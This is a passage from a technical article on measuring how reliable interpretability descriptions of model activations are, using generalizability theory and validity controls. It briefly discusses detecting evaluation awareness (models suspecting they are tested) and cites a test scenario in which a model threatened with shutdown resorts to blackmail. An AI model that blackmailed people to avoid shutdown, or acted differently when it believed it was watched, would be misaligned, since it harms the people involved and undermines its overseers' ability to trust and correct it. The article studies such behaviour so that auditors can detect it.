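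Two of their findings probably apply more widely. First, average scores hardly changed even though individual features moved up and down the ranking. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between .655 and .688 across the four collections of texts, although the intraclass correlation was only .15. Second, the descriptions of a feature remained similar by embedding distance even when their scores varied a lot, so a coefficient computed from distances between descriptions could be much higher than one computed from scores.

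### Evidence from language models as raters

Several G studies have used language models to rate ordinary text. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 models transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. In a fully crossed design, each model rated four aspects of the teaching with three kinds of prompt: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that added details of the rating scale. They analysed the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the class learned, so their variance components describe errors, not the ratings themselves.

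| Part of the variance in error | Share |
|---|---|
| Lessons, aspects of teaching, and their interaction | 14% |
| Effects that involve the model but not the prompt | 29% |
| Effects that involve the prompt but not the model | 5% |
| Effects that involve both | 19% |
| Remainder | 24% |

(The shares are sums of separately estimated medians, so they don't add up to 100%.)

Some models made larger errors everywhere, but this accounts for only 7% of the variance, and consistent differences between prompts account for 2%. The largest interaction, between model, lesson and aspect of teaching, accounts for 19%, which means that the models mostly made their errors on different cases.

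Hardy and Kim's object of measurement is the combination of a lesson and an aspect of teaching. Averaged over 16 models and three prompts, $E\rho^2$ is .66 and $\Phi$ is .55. These numbers show how consistently the models and prompts err on the same cases, so a high value would not be good news. For a single model and prompt, the rounded components give

$$E\rho^2 \approx \frac{.04}{.04+.19+.02+.24} \approx .08.$$

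Using three prompts with one model would raise this to about .13, and using 16 models with one prompt would raise it to about .46. The models therefore matter far more than the prompts in this study. The study can't measure the effect of seeds, because each model gave one answer per combination at a temperature of zero.

The best evidence on seeds comes from *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), which analyzes how many brands language models name in their answers. (Żatuchin's company uses the method in a commercial product.) In one dataset, three models each answered 250 questions five times. In another, Gemini answered each of five versions of a single question about gifts ten times. The score is the logarithm of the number of brands, and $G$ is the reliability over repeated runs.

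| Data | Variance between cells | Variance between runs | $G$, one run | $G$, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 questions, three models | .414 | .080 | .84 | .96 |
| Five versions of one question, one model | .006 | .082 | .07 | .27 |

A cell is one question put to one model. The variance between runs is almost the same in both datasets, but the variance between cells is about 70 times larger in the first. Five runs are therefore more than enough to tell apart the 250 different questions in the first dataset, but far too few to tell apart the five versions of one question in the second. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for everyone, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers, which came from synthetic data.

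The current version recommends a pilot study instead. Setting $G$ to .8 in the usual formula and solving for the number of runs gives

$$n = 4\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}.$$

This kind of prediction held in 37 of 39 cases across three independent datasets, with no outright failures. But the analysis doesn't separate models from questions, so it counts a model's consistent quirks as signal.

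*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined several applications in which language models judge or label text. One or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance. The choice of judge was most often the largest source, while temperature and repeated runs contributed much less.

### What carries over to activations

The formulas apply here unchanged, and the number of repetitions a study needs still depends on the objects being measured. Interpreters, like raters, probably disagree mainly about particular cases, rather than some being generally better or worse than others. The estimated components support this, since the interaction between secret words and oracles was larger than the difference between oracles.

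The sizes of the components probably don't carry over from ratings to descriptions. Chat models are trained on an enormous variety of instructions, while oracles are trained on a few kinds of question, so rewording could matter much more for oracles. Raters return a single number, but an interpreter writes sentences, and two draws at a temperature of 1 often give different answers. Interpreters for the same target are often closely related, which could make them agree more than unrelated raters do. Ratings also have no counterpart to the insertion position.

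The seed may therefore be the largest source of error in a single sampled description. It is also the easiest to reduce, because a new draw takes only one call. Disagreement between interpreters about particular activations is the best candidate for the largest error that remains after averaging over seeds, but this is a guess from indirect evidence. The rest of this section describes how to test it.

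### The design

As before, $p$ stands for activations, $q$ for templates, $m$ for interpreters, $j$ for insertion positions and $r$ for seeds. Activations, templates and interpreters are crossed, and seeds are nested within each combination of the other conditions.

Insertion positions are nested in interpreters because each trained interpreter has its own. "Layer 1" in one model isn't the same condition as "layer 1" in another, so the insertion positions of the four oracles in the study by Torrielli and colleagues share only the label.

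A score is then the sum of these effects:

$$\begin{aligned}X_{pqmjr} = \mu &+ \nu_p + \nu_q + \nu_m + \nu_{j:m} + \nu_{pq} + \nu_{pm} + \nu_{pj:m}\\ &+ \nu_{qm} + \nu_{qj:m} + \nu_{pqm} + \nu_{pqj:m} + \nu_{r:pqjm}.\end{aligned}$$

The colon means "within", so $\nu_{pj:m}$ is the extent to which an insertion position within interpreter $m$ changes the score of activation $p$ in particular. The relative error contains every effect that involves the activation, apart from $\nu_p$ itself:

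$$\begin{aligned}\sigma^2(\delta) = {}& \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n'_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n'_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pj:m}}{n'_m n'_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n'_q n'_m}\\ &+ \frac{\sigma^2_{pqj:m}}{n'_q n'_m n'_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:pqjm}}{n'_q n'_m n'_j n'_r}.\end{aligned}$$

Here $n'_j$ is the number of insertion positions per interpreter. The absolute error adds the effects that shift all activations alike:

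$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n'_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n'_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{j:m}}{n'_m n'_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n'_q n'_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qj:m}}{n'_q n'_m n'_j}.$$

With current interpreters, $n'_j$ is 1, so the data can't separate the effect of an interpreter from the effect of its insertion position. The study would estimate only the sums $\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{j:m}$, $\sigma^2_{pm}+\sigma^2_{pj:m}$ and so on. The coefficients would still be correct for interpreters at their trained positions, but researchers couldn't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the position. To separate the two effects, they would have to train an interpreter that accepts activations at several positions.

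NLAs don't fit this design either, because they use a fixed prompt, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues reproduce, and so can't be crossed with templates. Researchers could study NLAs separately, varying only the activation, the NLA and the seed.

A realistic version of the study could ask how strongly each activation indicates that the target model suspects a test, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Step | Number |
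|---|---|
| Activations, each from a different transcript | 100 |
| Templates | 6 |
| Interpreters for the same target model | 4 |
| Insertion positions per interpreter | 1 |
| Seeds per combination | 2 |
| **Descriptions** (100 × 6 × 4 × 1 × 2) | **4,800** |
| **Ratings**, if two judge models score every description | **9,600** |

Estimating the seed variance separately requires at least two seeds. The simplest way to handle the two judges is to treat them as fixed and average their ratings, but the results then apply only to those two judges.

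The activations should resemble those the audit will cover, because how much they vary affects every coefficient. If the study covers several kinds of state, it should estimate the variance components separately for each. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for two types of writing task, treating the types as fixed and the tasks within each type as a random sample.

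### Estimating the components

The classical method uses mean squares. With one insertion position per interpreter, three of the estimates are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{pqm} = \frac{MS_{pqm}-MS_r}{n_r}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{pm} = \frac{MS_{pm}-MS_{pqm}}{n_q n_r},$$

$$\hat\sigma^2_p = \frac{MS_p - MS_{pq} - MS_{pm} + MS_{pqm}}{n_q n_m n_r}.$$

Each subtraction removes the variance that other effects contribute to a mean square. For example, the average scores of activations differ partly because the activations interact with the templates and interpreters, so $\hat\sigma^2_p$ corrects for both interactions.

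The alternative is a mixed model, which gives every facet and interaction its own random effect and finds the variances that best fit the data, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). In Kishore's simulated ratings, both methods gave the same components to three decimals, but the mixed model has the advantage of not needing complete data. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than .001.

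**Negative estimates.** A variance component estimated from the difference between two mean squares can be negative, even though a true variance can't. This often happens when the true component is close to zero, and researchers usually report the estimate as zero, as REML software normally does automatically. A clearly negative estimate, however, suggests a problem with the model. In the study of features, two of the intraclass correlations for the draw of examples have 95% intervals entirely below zero. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, so the data probably violated the method's assumption that repeated scores are independent.

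**Yes-or-no scores.** A researcher can code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and proceed as usual, but the seed variance then depends on how common "yes" is. A logistic mixed model avoids this by working with log-odds, where the variation between draws has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$. The two methods give different reliability coefficients for the same data. If activations also have a variance of 3.29 in log-odds and half of the answers are "yes", the reliability of one draw is .50 on the log-odds scale but only about .36 for the scores of 0 and 1. A report should therefore name the scale, and an auditor who will use the share of "yes" answers needs the coefficient for the scores of 0 and 1.

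**Missing answers.** On Qwen3.6-27B, 14% of the oracle's answers in the secret-word study were empty, and Torrielli and colleagues counted them as wrong. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but in a study of content, empty answers could be mistaken for evidence that a state is absent. Żatuchin had 136 empty answers out of 3,750 and compared leaving them out with counting them as naming zero brands. Counting them raised the variance between runs from .080 to .111, although $G$ for five runs fell only from .96 to .95.

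Leaving answers out is safe only if they are missing at random, but an interpreter may well fail on the same activations every time. A study should choose a rule in advance and report the results both ways. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats the seed variance for a question as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that a model that always refuses doesn't look perfectly stable.

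### Facets with three or four conditions

The variance between interpreters is hard to estimate from four interpreters, however many activations they describe. If the scores are normally distributed and other errors are small, the 95% interval depends only on the number of conditions:

| Conditions in the facet | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
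| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

Hardy and Kim used three kinds of prompt. Their median estimate for the general effect of prompts is 2% of the variance, with an interval from 0% to 58%.

This affects $\Phi$ more than $E\rho^2$, because only $\Phi$ includes the general effects. Interactions with activations are easier to estimate, since every activation adds information. For example, Kishore's interval for the interaction between texts and models is narrow, from .126 to .191, even with only three models. But such an interval assumes that a fourth model would disagree with the others about as much as they disagree among themselves, and three models can't provide much evidence for that.

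More templates are cheap, and Kishore recommends six to ten. If no more interpreters exist, the researcher can treat the facet as fixed.

### Resampling words, contexts and questions together

A bootstrap can also give intervals, but it has to respect the structure of the data. If the secret-word study's 6,000 samples for each oracle and method were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of .32 would be .006. But they cover only twenty words. Using the components for words and oracles (.0120 and .0193), the standard error of an average over twenty words is

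$$\sqrt{\frac{.0120+.0193}{20}} \approx .040,$$

more than six times as large.

Torrielli and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole conditions. In each round, they

1. drew 20 words at random from the twenty, with replacement,
2. drew the context prompts and the questions in the same way,
3. kept every combination of the drawn words, contexts and questions, and
4. compared the methods again on the resulting data.

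They repeated this 1,000 times. Each main comparison, such as whether forced choice separates right answers from wrong ones better than repeated sampling does, came out the same way in at least 98% of rounds on every oracle. When they resampled only the words, the lowest figure was 99.8%. The conclusions therefore don't depend on a few particular words or prompts.

The procedure is less convincing for the questions, because there are only three. In one round out of nine, all three draws are the same question. The four-facet study would have the same problem with its four interpreters. A resampled set usually contains some interpreter twice, and the two copies agree perfectly, so the variance between interpreters in the resampled sets is on average only three quarters of the original estimate. Joint resampling works well for checking a comparison between two methods, but for the variance components,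 intervals from the mixed model are safer when a facet has few conditions.

### Spending a fixed budget

Once the components are known, a D study can compare ways of spending the same number of calls. Suppose the study produced these invented results, with each interpreter at its trained insertion position:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 |
| Activation × template | 0.20 |
| Activation × interpreter | 0.30 |
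| Activation × template × interpreter | 0.20 |
| Seeds | 0.50 |
| Templates | 0.05 |
| Interpreters | 0.15 |
| Template × interpreter | 0.05 |

Seeds are the largest source of error in a single description. An auditor who can afford twelve descriptions of each activation has these options, among others:

| Templates × interpreters × seeds | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 12 | .57 | .50 |
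| 12 × 1 × 1 | .73 | .65 |
| 1 × 4 × 3 | .73 | .68 |
| 6 × 2 × 1 | .81 | .75 |
| 3 × 4 × 1 | .83 | .79 |

Varying only the seed is the worst option, even though seeds cause the most error. Every new description uses a new seed anyway, so varying the templates and interpreters as well reduces seed error just as much and also reduces other errors. If all calls cost the same, one seed per combination of template and interpreter is always best.

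The best balance between templates and interpreters follows from their interactions with activations. For a fixed number of combinations, the error is smallest when

$$\frac{n'_m}{n'_q} = \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{\sigma^2_{pq}}.$$

The ratio of interpreters to templates here is 1.5. With twelve combinations, that gives about 2.8 templates and 4.2 interpreters, which round to three and four.

Training another interpreter may take weeks, while adding another template requires no training. The auditor can use the variance components to judge whether another interpreter is worthwhile. With one interpreter, $E\rho^2$ can't exceed $1/(1+0.30) \approx .77$, however many templates and seeds the auditor uses. With two, the limit is .87.

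The best design changes if the auditor wants an average over many activations, such as how suspicious a model is in general. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses D studies for such averages and trades off the number of items against the number of prompts and repetitions. With the invented components, if one interpreter describes 100 activations once each using one template, the average has a standard error of 0.52 points. If four interpreters describe the same 25 activations, the number of calls is still 100, but the standard error falls to 0.40. Adding activations to the first design would hardly help, because the template and interpreter shift the scores of all activations by the same amount, and those shifts alone would give a standard error of 0.50 points.

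The auditor can estimate the components in a pilot before committing to a large study. For example, a pilot with 30 activations, four templates, three interpreters and two seeds needs 720 descriptions. The activations need to be as varied as those in the planned audit, because the estimates can be very imprecise if they vary too little. Żatuchin used five versions of one question and got an estimate of 56 runs, with a lower limit of 19 and no upper limit, because the questions didn't differ at all in 35% of the bootstrap rounds.

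## Can a description be reliable and still be false?

The universe score includes any error that every acceptable template, seed and interpreter shares, and averaging over more conditions doesn't reduce such an error.

Let $t_p$ be how far the truth about activation $p$ lies above or below the average, and let $b_p$ be the error that all conditions share. The object effect is then $\nu_p = t_p + b_p$, and its variance is

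$$\sigma^2_p = \sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_b + 2\sigma_{tb},$$

where $\sigma_{tb}$ is the covariance between the truth and the shared error. If the error is unrelated to the truth or tends to exaggerate it, $\sigma^2_p$ increases and both coefficients rise. An error that is identical for all activations has no variance, so it changes neither coefficient. If every interpreter overrates suspicion by one point, even $\Phi$ misses the problem, because it only compares conditions with each other.

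### A bias that raises the coefficient

Kishore built a shared error into the simulated ratings of student requests by making all three language models, but not the simulated human raters, reward length for its own sake. The usual checks didn't detect this error. Agreement between runs and $E\rho^2$ were both high. The average over four prompts and three models correlated at .88 with the mean of three human raters and differed from it by only .01 standard deviations. It also agreed with individual raters at least as well as they agreed with one another.

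The bias appeared only when Kishore regressed the difference between model and human scores on the length of the text. For each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, the models' scores rose 0.23 points more than the human raters' scores.

The published figures are enough to work out what this did to the signal. The human averages have a standard deviation of about 1 point and correlate at .38 with length, so their covariance with length is about .38. A bias of 0.23 points per standard deviation therefore adds

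$$0.23^2 + 2 \times 0.23 \times 0.38 \approx 0.23$$

to the universe-score variance. The actual difference between the models' variance (1.089) and the human raters' (0.871) is 0.22, so the length bias can explain all of it. If the other errors stayed the same, removing the bias would lower $E\rho^2$ for a single rating from .74 to .69. A researcher who fixed the problem would see reliability get worse.

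Kishore's regression also has a weakness. If the models merely spread their scores more widely than people do, the difference between their scores and people's will correlate with anything related to ability, including length. Kishore suggests adding the human mean to the regression to guard against this.

This method needs human scores and a guess about what the bias might be. An auditor of activations can guess at some likely biases, but she has no human raters who can score a vector by looking at it.

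### Recovering the text instead of the state

An interpreter that relies on text inversion can be very consistent because the words near the activation stay the same across seeds, templates and interpreters.

An earlier safety test of activation oracles checked for this by keeping the words the same and changing the model's state. The testers gave Qwen3-32B 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that left out necessary information. For example, one version said a swimming pool was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, and the other gave its floor area as 250 square metres but no dimensions. The testers found 54 neutral phrases that the model wrote in response to both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for each phrase from both versions.

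The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

These answers still differ from phrase to phrase, and that variation would look like signal in a G study. Coded as 0 and 1, the answers have a total variance of about .24. Only about .009 of that, or 4%, comes from differences between the two versions of the same phrase. The other 96% comes from differences between phrases and the problems they belong to. If the oracle gave the same answers again with new seeds, a study that ignored the pairing would find high reliability for the claim that information is missing.

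The test doesn't fully establish why the oracle failed. Qwen's activations may not have encoded the fact that the problem was incomplete, in which case the oracle had nothing to find. A probe that could detect the incompleteness from the same activations would rule this out.

The testers also edited the target model's earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle received activations from the same tokens, ". Wait,", before and after the edit, and its answer correctly changed from algebra to digits. However, "units digit" appeared in the text just before those tokens. Across 15 edited examples, every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens. The oracle was therefore using information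 from outside the tokens it was given, but possibly only about nearby words.

Training may be part of the cause. Bauer and colleagues argue that training on the questions in Pan and colleagues' dataset rewards little beyond text inversion. For their replacement questions, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Oracles trained with their full recipe did significantly better on a test in their benchmark that uses identical tokens from different contexts. The recipe also changed the layers, the insertion strength and the other training text, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new questions.

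### Answering from the interpreter's own knowledge

As in the Mount Everest example, a correct fact in a description may come from the interpreter's own knowledge instead of the activation. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways. They began by giving an ordinary language model the source text and the question, with no activations at all. The table shows average accuracy on the six tasks about currencies, dishes, athletes, products and stars:

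| Method | Input besides the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreter | Activations | .64 | .61 |
| Patchscopes, right in any output | One activation | .38 | .27 |
| Ordinary language model | Source text | .64 | .68 |

The activations gave no advantage over the text, so these tasks can't show whether an interpreter's descriptions contain any information about the target model beyond its input.

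Next, they tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for an interpreter to answer this way. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstruction and averaged .64, compared with .61 for the trained interpreter on the same layer. Text inversion could therefore produce the interpreter's results, though this doesn't prove that the interpreter reconstructs the text internally.

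The more revealing experiments used biographies of fictional people, which only the target model had learned. In the original set, a person's name gave clues to their country, favourite food and other attributes. In a second set the attributes were shuffled, and in a third they were invented. The trained interpreter named the right country 72% of the time in the original set, 3% in the shuffled set and never in the invented set, although tests confirmed that the target model had learned the invented facts.

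With the shuffled set, the interpreter's answers matched the original attributes better than the attributes the target model had learned. The answers mostly reflected what the name suggested. Such answers would probably be very reliable, since a name that sounds Italian suggests Italy whatever the seed or the wording. Using several interpreters built from the same base model wouldn't help much to detect the error, because they share the association.

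Li and colleagues also reversed the situation by training the interpreter on the invented facts and using a target model that had not been trained on them. An interpreter that reported only information from the target would have scored zero, but the trained interpreter averaged .27 over the six attributes and Patchscopes averaged .37. When the target had been trained on the facts too, the averages were .24 and .35, so training the target made no visible difference. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of these scores, but they don't explain why training the target on the facts failed to raise them.

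These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and interpreters trained only on Pan and colleagues' data. Interpreters with broader training may depend less on their own knowledge, but researchers have to show this for the interpreter they use.

### False claims that survive training

Confabulations can also be stable. If an NLA makes the same false claim about an activation every time, the claim counts as signal. A made-up detail that changes with every draw is ordinary seed error and lowers the coefficient.

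Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the source text stayed roughly flat throughout NLA training, even though false claims shouldn't help anyone rebuild an activation. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a real collection of such records that the text didn't mention.

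Lek and colleagues found that the problem got worse with training. They repeated the training recipe on three open models and tracked an index that combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects. The index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of .78, .96 and .90. Because the index also counts writing defects, these correlations are weaker evidence about false claims alone. The other study used different models and judges, which may be why it found a flat rate instead of a rising one.

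Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction reward. Suppose all activations have length 1, and let $\mu(z)$ be the average of the activations that could have produced the description $z$. The lowest expected squared error that any reconstructor can achieve with a vector of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert.$$

The reward therefore depends only on this average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If it points left or right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions, but it earns no reward. Left and right average to zero, so the error is still 2, the same as with no description.

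Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy that lies between "up" and "right" could have come from either, and "horizontal" shows that it came from "right". The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-8B, while the descriptions remained about equally useful for prediction. Most of the checked claims still failed, and the new reward still doesn't check claims against the text.

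*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a more general argument against using reconstruction as a test of truth. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one if it points to the right region of activation space. Suppose a description claims that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it reflects a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would make the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new words point to a different region.

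The paper's argument is conceptual and comes with no new experiment, but it fits the finding that NLAs started from false guesses can reconstruct activations almost as well as ordinary NLAs. The argument also implies that claims about what a state does need the most care, because auditors usually want to know this and the reconstruction score provides little evidence about it.

### What consistency does tell an auditor

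Consistency is still some evidence of truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text. For each claim about the final token, they counted how many of the earlier descriptions made the same claim. The claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

This makes sense if many false claims appear by chance in a single draw. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of all claims are true, and that true claims recur 60% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 claims, 15 true and 15 false ones would recur, so a recurring claim would have a 50% chance of being true, up from 25%. If the false claims came from a shared error and also recurred 60% of the time, recurrence would provide no information about whether a claim is true.

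Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such transcripts, each involving a different language, NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. This theme led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

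Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor provides some evidence about whether a claim is true. They call it a weak verifier because the result was noisy for individual texts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* interprets this result differently. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. The paper argues that if the reconstruction score measured truth, all false claims should be equally useless. It suggests that the score instead measures how close a claim's wording is to the right region, and that true claims are closer on average. Either interpretation allows the score to be a rough guide for claims about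 the text, but not for claims about the model's reasoning, which the experiment didn't test.

The best evidence that consistent answers can reflect the target's state comes from Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word task. All twenty target models received the same messages, so recovering those messages couldn't reveal the word. Agreement between samples was still a fairly good guide to which answers were correct.

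Oracles can pass this test and fail the one with the incomplete problems, even though both keep the words the same, probably because the secret word is much easier to detect. In experiments by Bersia and Gaintseva, probes identified the hidden word from a model's activations with at least 98% accuracy, even when the model was doing arithmetic or answering unrelated questions. (The probes were trained and tested on activations from the same models, so they may have identified the model instead of the word.) Fine-tuning a model on a single secret seems to leave a strong and permanent trace, while a passing suspicion or an unnoticed gap in a problem may leave a much weaker one. Success with secret words therefore doesn't guarantee success in an audit.

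Wrong answers can also have high agreement on the secret-word task. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on a model with a secret often missed that model's word, and many of them gave most of the probability to a wrong token. An auditor who kept only answers with high agreement could keep these errors.

### Controls that test validity

More repetitions can't expose an error that they all share, so an auditor has to change something that should affect a true description and check whether the description, or the target model, changes as expected.

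| Control | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Asks the same question without inserting an activation | The same claim appears |
| Text only | Gives a language model the source text instead of the activation | It gives the same answer |
| Swapped activation | Inserts an activation from the same words in a different context | The description stays the same |
| Causal edit | Edits the claim, turns the edit into a vector and adds it to the target's activation | The target's behavior doesn't change as the claim predicts |

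Running the interpreter with no activation measures what it would have written anyway. One safety test of oracles used this control with topics that Chinese models often refuse to discuss, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle's answers sometimes contained more information about these topics without activations than with them. The oracle and the target were both versions of Qwen3, so the oracle already had the information, and its training seems to have weakened its tendency to censor these topics. Without the control, its answers would have looked like evidence of information the target was censoring.

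An empty slot is an unusual input for an oracle, though, and may produce unusual answers. A useful second control is to insert activations from unrelated texts. If a claim appears for 70% of the relevant activations and 60% of the unrelated ones, most of the 70% reflects how often the claim appears regardless of whether the activation is relevant.

A text-only baseline should use a model at least as capable as the interpreter, or the comparison will favour the activations. Bauer and colleagues suggest also giving that model the same training, with text in place of activations. An early version of this baseline performed about as well as their oracle, but they don't consider the result strong evidence.

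On some tasks, activations do add information beyond the text. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change its mind. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B's own score with the full text. In another test, researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations. The model's text barely changed, and a language model that read it found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change in the activations.

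The description may still be true if the text-only model gives the same answer. For example, a target model that reads an angry message may well represent the anger. But in that case the description isn't evidence of anything the auditor couldn't have learned from the message.

**Swapped activations.** The strictest version of this test keeps the words identical, as in the test with incomplete problems. Swapping activations between unrelated texts is easier, but an interpreter can pass that version by recovering the topic. Li and colleagues suggest separating the target's knowledge from the interpreter's by finding inputs that the two models would answer differently. If the interpreter switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reporting the target's knowledge.

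A developer who uses a swap test in training should keep a different one for evaluation. Bauer and colleagues included a swap test in the reward when they trained their oracle further. Some scores improved and others fell, and they weren't confident that the new oracle was more useful.

**Causal edits.** An NLA's reconstructor can turn an edited description back into an activation, so a researcher can test a claim by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two rebuilt activations, they changed the target's activation $h$ to

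$$h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of the attempts succeeded in producing the new rhyme. Some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended in "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the rebuilt one instead, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

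Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely anywhere, which would explain the new rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the vector had a larger effect than a random one. The edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number, so the model had to combine the new information with the request. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behavior, and the experiment doesn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

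*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these edits show a causal connection but questions what they show about the state. Adding the "penalty" vector may work like adding a sentence to the prompt. The original state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and the edit might have the same effect in each case.

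The same difficulty arises with evaluation awareness, where nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect a test:

- They compared evaluations with real use.
- They added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic.

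The share of transcripts in which NLA descriptions mentioned a test generally fell after the rewriting, as expected. It never rose, but some of the decreases were small enough to be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions depend on something that differs between tests and real use. But the results could be the same if the model's activations represented only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, without any belief about being tested. A researcher could separate these explanations with artificial-looking prompts that the model has good reason to consider real, and realistic prompts that it has good reason to consider tests.

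## What should be reported before a description is trusted?

The coefficient an auditor should report depends on her claim. She needs $E\rho^2$ for a comparison, such as the claim that a model suspects a test more often in benchmarks than in real conversations, provided she measured both in the same way. If she instead makes an absolute claim, such as that the model suspects a test in 20% of benchmark transcripts, she needs $\Phi$. Kishore also recommends $\Phi$ for comparisons between studies that used different prompts.

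### The case of evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if at least one description from 50 random tokens suggested that the model suspected a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned such a suspicion in its output. But they present the flagged share as a relative measure and warn that it isn't calibrated, so a share of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

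One reason is the any-of-50 rule, which flags a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, and which they call arbitrary. Suppose each description has a 0.45% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. An auditor who describes 50 tokens per transcript will flag 20% of transcripts, but she would flag 4% with 10 tokens and 59% with 200. An evaluation with twice the rate of mentions would have more of its transcripts flagged at each of these sample sizes, so comparisons between evaluations are more reliable than the percentage flagged in any one of them.

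Even the comparison can fail if the responses differ in length. One evaluation tests whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The model openly mentioned a test in more of these transcripts than the NLA flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long and the mention took up only a small part, so random tokens often missed it. (Descriptions of tokens near the mention didn't show awareness of a test either, which is harder to explain.) If a suspicion is readable at exactly 20 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them 98% of the time in a 300-token response, but only 29% of the time in a 3,000-token response.

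Absolute scores from activation oracles have a similar weakness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered evaluation scores by about 10%.

A study of essay marking shows how much the two coefficients can differ. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) had 24 automated systems mark exam essays by learners of English. Each system paired one of six language models, which turned the essay into a vector, with one of four methods for turning the vector into a mark. All were trained on essays written in 2000.

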